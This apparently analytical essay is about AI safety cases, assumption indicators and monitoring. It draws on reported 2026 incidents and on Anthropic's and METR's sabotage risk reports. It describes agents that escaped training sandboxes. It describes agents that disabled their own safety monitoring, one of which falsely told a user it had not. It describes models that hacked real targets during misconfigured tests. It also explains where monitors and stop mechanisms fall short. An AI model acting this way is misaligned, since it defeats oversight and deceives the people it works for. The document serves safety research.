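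September's detection is better evidence because the gap was new, the agent was still running, and OpenAI had not been able to adjust its monitors to this case. But it is a single success. A monitor that catches 5% of escapes would have a 5% chance of catching a single escape, so the lower limit on the detection rate, with 95% confidence, is 5%. If the monitors caught ten out of ten independent escapes, the limit would rise to about 74%.

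Even ten detections could make the monitors look better than they are, because an escape they missed would enter the record only if somebody noticed it another way. OpenAI has a partial remedy. The first stage of its system looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that this stage does not flag to a second stage for a closer look. This helps estimate what the first stage misses, but not what both stages miss. The sampling also does not cover the most advanced training runs, which go straight to the second stage. For those, OpenAI could arrange different kinds of harmless escapes, without telling the people who build the monitors, and count how many the system finds.

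### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system to handle the part of the September response that had failed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

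Researchers at OpenAI often change the code for individual jobs, so the company put this control in the software that runs its models, where it does not depend on a job shutting itself down correctly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system. Anthropic had no such check on its contractor platforms while the classifiers there were not blocking anything.

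CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. If Control Room had worked as described in September, and staff had used the full 30 minutes to decide, the run would have ended within about 46 minutes of the escape. It actually took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. The July agents took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face after escaping, so either delay would have been short enough to stop them before they got there, though a faster agent would leave less time.

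Control Room stops a model's output, but the research process around the model may continue. A program that an agent had already started on another machine would presumably keep running, so staff would have to find it. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### The arrangement since November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current arrangement, which has three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and wider release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. It trains its frontier models in virtual machines on clusters that it has cut off from the internet.

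Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape this environment, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This should be a harder test than a one-time check by people, since the attackers improve as OpenAI's models do. Still, a model in training may be more capable than the models that tested its sandbox.

Isolation also makes training less like real use. A model trained without the live internet first encounters it when OpenAI's staff start using the model. IT之家 reports that staff can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, controls in the surrounding product and monitoring.

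Agents had already interfered with that monitoring in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases in internal coding work. One involved the agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent migrating a program removed its monitoring and falsely told the user that it had not. Neither led to a breach of an outside service. OpenAI is making monitoring harder for agents to disable and investigating whether its agents tend to evade it. In December, OpenAI said that its evaluations of GPT-6.2 also test whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

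## Safety arguments with checked assumptions, 2024–2026

OpenAI's safety case for the September training run stated its assumptions about internet access and monitoring, so the company could check each of them after the agent got out. The company had also assumed that a flagged run would stop automatically, but it recognized this assumption only when the run kept going.

### The parts of a safety case

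Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the makers of a safety case must be able to defend its argument. Engineers in other dangerous industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

Suppose that a letting agency uses an AI agent to pay the tradespeople who repair its flats. About 3,000 of its invoices each year are for more than £1,000, and staff check those before the money goes out. A safety case for this agent has five parts:

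- **Claim:** on average, no more than one wrong payment above £1,000 goes out each year.
- **Sub-claims:** the agent gets no more than 0.2% of these invoices wrong, and staff catch at least 90% of its mistakes.
- **Evidence:** the agent handled 1,500 old invoices without a mistake, which supports the 0.2% limit by the rule of three. In a trial with deliberately wrong payments, staff caught at least 90%.
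- **Assumptions:** new invoices resemble the old ones, and staff check them as carefully as they did in the trial.
- **Context:** the version of the model, the bank accounts it can use, and the £1,000 limit.

If both sub-claims are true, the agency can expect at most

3,000 × 0.002 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.6 wrong payments a year,

which is within the limit of one. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which number to question. The 90% is the obvious candidate, because staff probably paid more attention during the trial than they will on an ordinary Friday.

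### Attaching indicators to claims

In a dynamic safety case, developers attach an assumption indicator to each claim that may stop being true. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they mark that claim for review, along with every claim that depends on it. UL 4600 already requires something similar for automated vehicles.

The letting agency can work out a threshold from its own argument. Let N be the number of large invoices a year, p the agent's error rate, s the share of errors that staff catch, and L the number of wrong payments the agency will accept. The main claim requires that

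N × p × (1 − s) ≤ L, so s ≥ 1 − L / (N × p) = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 83%.

To measure s, the agency could add 40 fake invoices with errors to the queue every three months. If staff caught 33 or fewer, their score would be below 83%, and both the sub-claim about staff and the main claim would be in doubt. The agency would not need to retest the agent on old invoices, because the agent's error rate doesn't depend on the staff. The agency could require a second person to check large payments while it looked for the cause.

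A low score can also happen by chance. Staff who catch 90% of errors on average would score 33 or lower in about 10% of tests. If their average fell to 70%, they would score that low in about 98% of tests. The indicator is therefore good at detecting a large decline, but a breach is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the claim is false.

The threshold depends on other assumptions, such as the number of invoices. If the agency grows and handles 6,000 large invoices a year, staff have to catch 92% of errors to keep wrong payments below one a year. Staff who still catch 90% would fall short, but an alarm set at 83% would not go off. Someone therefore has to track the number of invoices too, and recalculate the threshold when it changes.

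Software can mark the affected claims automatically if the developer has recorded which claims depend on which. People still have to judge whether a low score was bad luck and whether the agency should stop using the agent in the meantime.

### A safety case for a training run

The letting agency could test its agent before relying on it, but a developer about to train a new model can't test it yet. Any claim about what the model will be able to do is therefore a forecast, and the rest of the safety argument has to come from the safeguards around the model, such as its isolation, the monitors and the means of stopping it.

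In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. This made the start of training depend on the safeguards, as a safety case written in advance would.

The September incident suggests how detailed such a case needs to be. The claim that monitors will notice an escape covers only detection. The case also depends on someone reading the alert, deciding what to do and having a working way to stop the run. OpenAI could have tested each of these assumptions before training by staging a harmless escape and timing the response. A rehearsal would probably have shown that flagged runs did not stop automatically.

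### Keeping a register of assumptions

A safety case can contain dozens of assumptions, supported by evidence of very different quality. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss how to keep track of such assumptions in risk models, which break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate the likelihood and damage. A model of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for instance, contains assumptions about how often attackers try, how skilled they have to be at each step, how well defences work and how much the AI helps.

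They suggest recording the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them, and how confident people are in them. Whoever maintains the model can then see which assumptions new information probably affects. In its register, the letting agency might record high confidence in the number of invoices, which comes from its accounts, and low confidence in the 90%, which comes from one trial. If a supplier changed its invoice format, the agency could look up everything that depends on new invoices resembling old ones.

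The workshop participants thought that incident databases, intelligence about attackers and logs of how people use models could provide such news. Whether this works depends on who can see the information and who has the authority and resources to act on it. An outside group that maintains a risk model gets little help from a company's usage logs if it can't read them.

A list with one line for each assumption can hide connections between the assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. In the letting agency, an unfamiliar invoice might confuse the agent and be hard for staff to check. Multiplying 0.2% by 10% would then underestimate the number of wrong payments, even if both figures were correct on average.

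### Reviews by date and reviews by event

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule was not enough and that important changes in the evidence should prompt an update. Their examples included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption. With only a fixed schedule, developers may review too rarely when things change quickly and may waste effort when nothing has changed.

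If a developer reviews its safety case every six months, an assumption that fails at a random time will go unnoticed for three months on average and six at most. These figures hold only if the review finds the failure. The classifier gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months, during which the company published a scheduled report without noticing the gap.

Reviews prompted by events have the opposite weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing the event. People are unlikely to report that reviewers have gradually stopped reading, or that users have started giving an agent longer jobs. A scheduled review gives people a reason to look for such changes. The EU's Code of Practice requires both kinds of review, and the combination makes sense as long as the people doing the scheduled review look for assumptions missing from the list as well as rechecking those on it.

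### Anthropic's list of what would undermine its argument

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.

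Anthropic then listed 13 claims that its argument depended on and gave, for each claim, an example of something that would put it in doubt. Some examples included a number. The February 2026 report had a revised list, also with 13 entries. The table shows five of the claims.

| Claim | What would put it in doubt, 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities do not undermine the alignment audit | Better reasoning, equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025 | Same, measured from Claude Opus 4.6 |
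| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | A risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility | Same |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain equal to five times the computation | Same |
| Safeguards around the model still work against it | Not on the list | For example, a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it | Not on the list |

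SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one without getting caught. Anthropic said that no single test could settle whether a model had become much better at hidden sabotage, but that a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena would clearly be a reason for concern.

Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October, after internal and outside reviews. It checked its newer models against the list of assumptions, which was specific enough to show that the argument covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The report was therefore out of date for two models when Anthropic published it, but readers could see which ones. The company did not have to act on this finding because its scaling policy did not yet rely on the report.

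For some entries, Anthropic also described a response. If it trained a new model for wide use, it could repeat part of the alignment audit and check that the results were no worse. A model that did much of its reasoning outside readable text would usually require a full revision of the report. Most entries described only when there would be cause for concern, without stating a response.

### What changed between the two lists

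In its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic said it expected major technology companies, including in some cases other frontier AI developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially. The claim that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale would therefore have been hard to defend by then. Anthropic still analysed the danger that Claude might sabotage research at such a company. It gave moderate weight to the model's lack of any consistent motive for sabotage and to the chance that the other company would notice. It gave little weight to its own terms of service, because privacy limits how well it can enforce them.

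Anthropic relaxed a deployment condition for models that its staff use before the alignment audit is complete. In 2025 it wrote that such small-scale use would not seriously undermine its conclusions if any ability to affect the real world came with "hands-on human oversight". In February the condition became "meaningful oversight or monitoring", so an automated monitor could now take the place of a person. The change may have been reasonable, given how much work the company's agents were doing, but it appeared in a footnote, and a reader would have to compare the two reports to find it.

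The indicator in the entry about visibility counts people, and that count can stay high while nobody is watching a particular agent. Nobody saw the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's computers, even though many technical staff were presumably using the same model elsewhere. The share of the model's actions that monitors can see would be a better indicator.

The entry about reasoning has a more useful threshold because it measures progress at the pace of early 2025. If progress speeds up, a new model reaches the threshold sooner, and Anthropic has to reassess sooner. A threshold of "three months of progress" at the current pace would have allowed larger jumps between reassessments as progress sped up.

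### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic said it expected to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover all its models, including those that only its staff use. The first rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April Anthropic issued a separate update for Claude Mythos Preview, adding a review prompted by an event to the regular schedule.

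In its next full report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The company's June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought that its individual claims implied a very low risk, but chose "low" for the August rating because it had become less certain of them. Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

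A simple formula explains how doubt about an argument can matter more than the risk the argument calculates. Let r_arg be the risk if the argument is sound, r_wrong the risk if it isn't, and u the probability that it isn't. The overall risk is

r = (1 − u) × r_arg + u × r_wrong

With invented values of 0.1% for r_arg, 10% for r_wrong and 5% for u, the overall risk is about 0.6%, six times what the argument alone implies. Even if Anthropic improved its safeguards until r_arg was zero, the total would still be 0.5%. In this example, the best way to reduce the rating would be to lower u by finding better evidence about covert abilities.

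Neither rating comes with a number, so an outsider can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low". Anthropic had explained in the pilot report that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. Making up a figure would be worse than giving none. But indicators need thresholds, and it is hard to say what result would move a rating from "low" to "moderate" if the words have no agreed meaning.

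The August report covered events up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its security incident. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover, and had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, and it could publish another update if one of its claims failed. Because its models change so quickly, publishing a short notice that a particular claim is under review would be more useful than waiting for the next long report.

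### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these arguments. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

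METR was more critical of another part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk could still be very low, but a safety case is supposed to let other people check its conclusion, so it fails if the support is weak, even if the conclusion is true.

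METR (2026) published two versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised another version if Anthropic's changes to its public report materially affected METR's opinions. Developers could do the same with their safety cases, so that readers could see which claims had changed since the last version.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review for the August report. It did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The report did include a review by Claude. Like Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measurement. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but Claude can't stand in for an independent reviewer because it is the system under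 assessment.

### Four assumptions with indicators

Some of the assumptions that failed in the 2026 incidents would be easy to monitor. The table gives an indicator, a threshold and an action for four of them. The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer would have to derive its own from the risk it is willing to accept, as the letting agency did.

| Assumption | Indicator | Illustrative threshold | Action |
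|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic passes a classifier | A harmless test message that the classifier should block, sent by every route each day | One message gets through | Close the route until the classifier works, then search the stored conversations |
| People review consequential actions | Share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers reject | Below 80% over a month | Hold such actions for a second reviewer, and recalculate the risk with the lower figure |
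| Tests have no internet access | Attempts by staff to reach an outside website from inside the test, before it starts and every hour | One attempt succeeds | Stop every test that shares the network, and check what the models did |
| Deployed tasks are no longer than tested ones | Share of runs longer than the longest well-tested length | More than 1 in 1,000 | Limit the length of runs until tests cover longer ones |

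The assumptions about the classifier and the internet are absolute ("all" and "no"), so the threshold for each is a single failure. One message that gets through proves the assumption false, although the cause may turn out to be trivial. Review and task length are matters of degree, so their thresholds require a judgement about how much decline is acceptable.

"Well-tested" also needs a definition, which might be 300 runs of a given length without a serious failure. By the rule of three, that limits the failure rate to about 1%. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of a Claude Code turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If its developer had tested runs of up to 30 minutes in this way, the indicator would have crossed its threshold during that period.

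Trying to open a website would probably have exposed the misconfigured environment that Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but not the unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's package store. This check can therefore be good evidence that an environment is configured correctly, but only weak evidence that it can contain a model.

The action taken when review falls short also has to avoid making the problem worse. If reviewers approve too many dangerous requests because they are overloaded, giving every request a second reviewer doubles the work. The developer might do better to block some actions entirely, which would leave fewer requests to review.

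### False assurance and false alarms

A page of indicators that are all within their limits can make people overconfident. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes. He points to the misconfigured tests, in which, by his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real targets in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

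This objection is hard to answer for indicators that wait for something to go wrong, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved model both result in no alerts. It applies less to the indicators in the table, three of which rely on planted failures or direct checks. If nobody sends the daily test message, its absence is visible. Planted tests still share a weakness with other evaluations, since reviewers may learn to recognise fake requests and a model may recognise a staged escape.

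Indicators cost money, and Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants already considered risk modelling and AI evaluation under-resourced. False alarms add to the cost. Suppose that a developer has 13 independent indicators, as many as there are entries in Anthropic's list, and that each one raises a false alarm in one quarter out of ten. The chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is

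1 − 0.9^13 ≈ 75%.

Repeating a measurement before acting on it is a better remedy for frequent false alarms than loosening the thresholds, which people will be tempted to do if they investigate a false alarm in most quarters. If the letting agency's staff still caught 90% of errors, they would fail two tests in a row only about 1% of the time, compared with about 95% if they had slipped to catching 70%. Waiting for the second test delays the response, which is acceptable for invoices but not for a model that may have reached the internet.

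### Assumptions that nobody listed

No indicator exists for an assumption that nobody has thought of. Even a carefully kept register would not have included Anthropic's contractor platforms in February. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model covering only some possible scenarios may underestimate the total risk. They suggest that many current methods may produce lower limits on risk, which are useful for comparing safeguards but much less useful for showing that a system is safe.

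In 2025 and again in February 2026, Anthropic said that it was not arguing that its list of routes to catastrophe was sufficient, and made narrower claims instead. In August it made "threat modeling is sufficient" an explicit claim. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks that how a company handles eight dangers it specifically prepared for is little evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one. It would be better evidence if the company had designed its defences without those dangers in mind.

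Stating the claim that the list is sufficient at least allows people to test it. After each new incident, at the company or elsewhere, Anthropic could ask outsiders whether the assumption that failed was on its most recent list. If six of the next ten incidents broke assumptions that weren't on the list, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The share of incidents that broke unlisted assumptions would be an assumption indicator. A developer could calculate it from other companies' incidents without waiting for its own, though it would still miss failures that nobody discovers.

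### Who judges the indicators

Several entries in Anthropic's list depend on judgement, such as whether a model that has passed an alignment audit attempts something "egregiously misaligned", or whether an audit produces "major new concerning findings". Anthropic decides whether an event fits these descriptions, and also faces the consequences if it does. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a competitor would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covered. He thinks companies should be able to relax thresholds, but should need a much stronger justification when a release is waiting.

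A developer has to write the first version of a safety case because nobody else knows its systems well enough. Some of the workshop participants similarly proposed that developers produce at least a baseline risk model, and that outsiders check and challenge it with independent information. Participants also thought that an organisation that advises a developer should not later audit it.

Outsiders may need details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Jackson and colleagues describe support for sharing general findings widely while restricting details to trusted technical bodies, and for legally protecting companies that disclose a risk before fixing it. They also cite NASA's aviation reporting system, which was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

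Numerical indicators are easier for outsiders to check than general statements of concern. An outside auditor who receives the raw results can see that reviewers rejected 74% of planted requests in March, without relying on the developer's account. It would be better still if the auditor chose when and where to plant the requests, because a developer that knows which route the next test message will take can make sure the classifier is running there.
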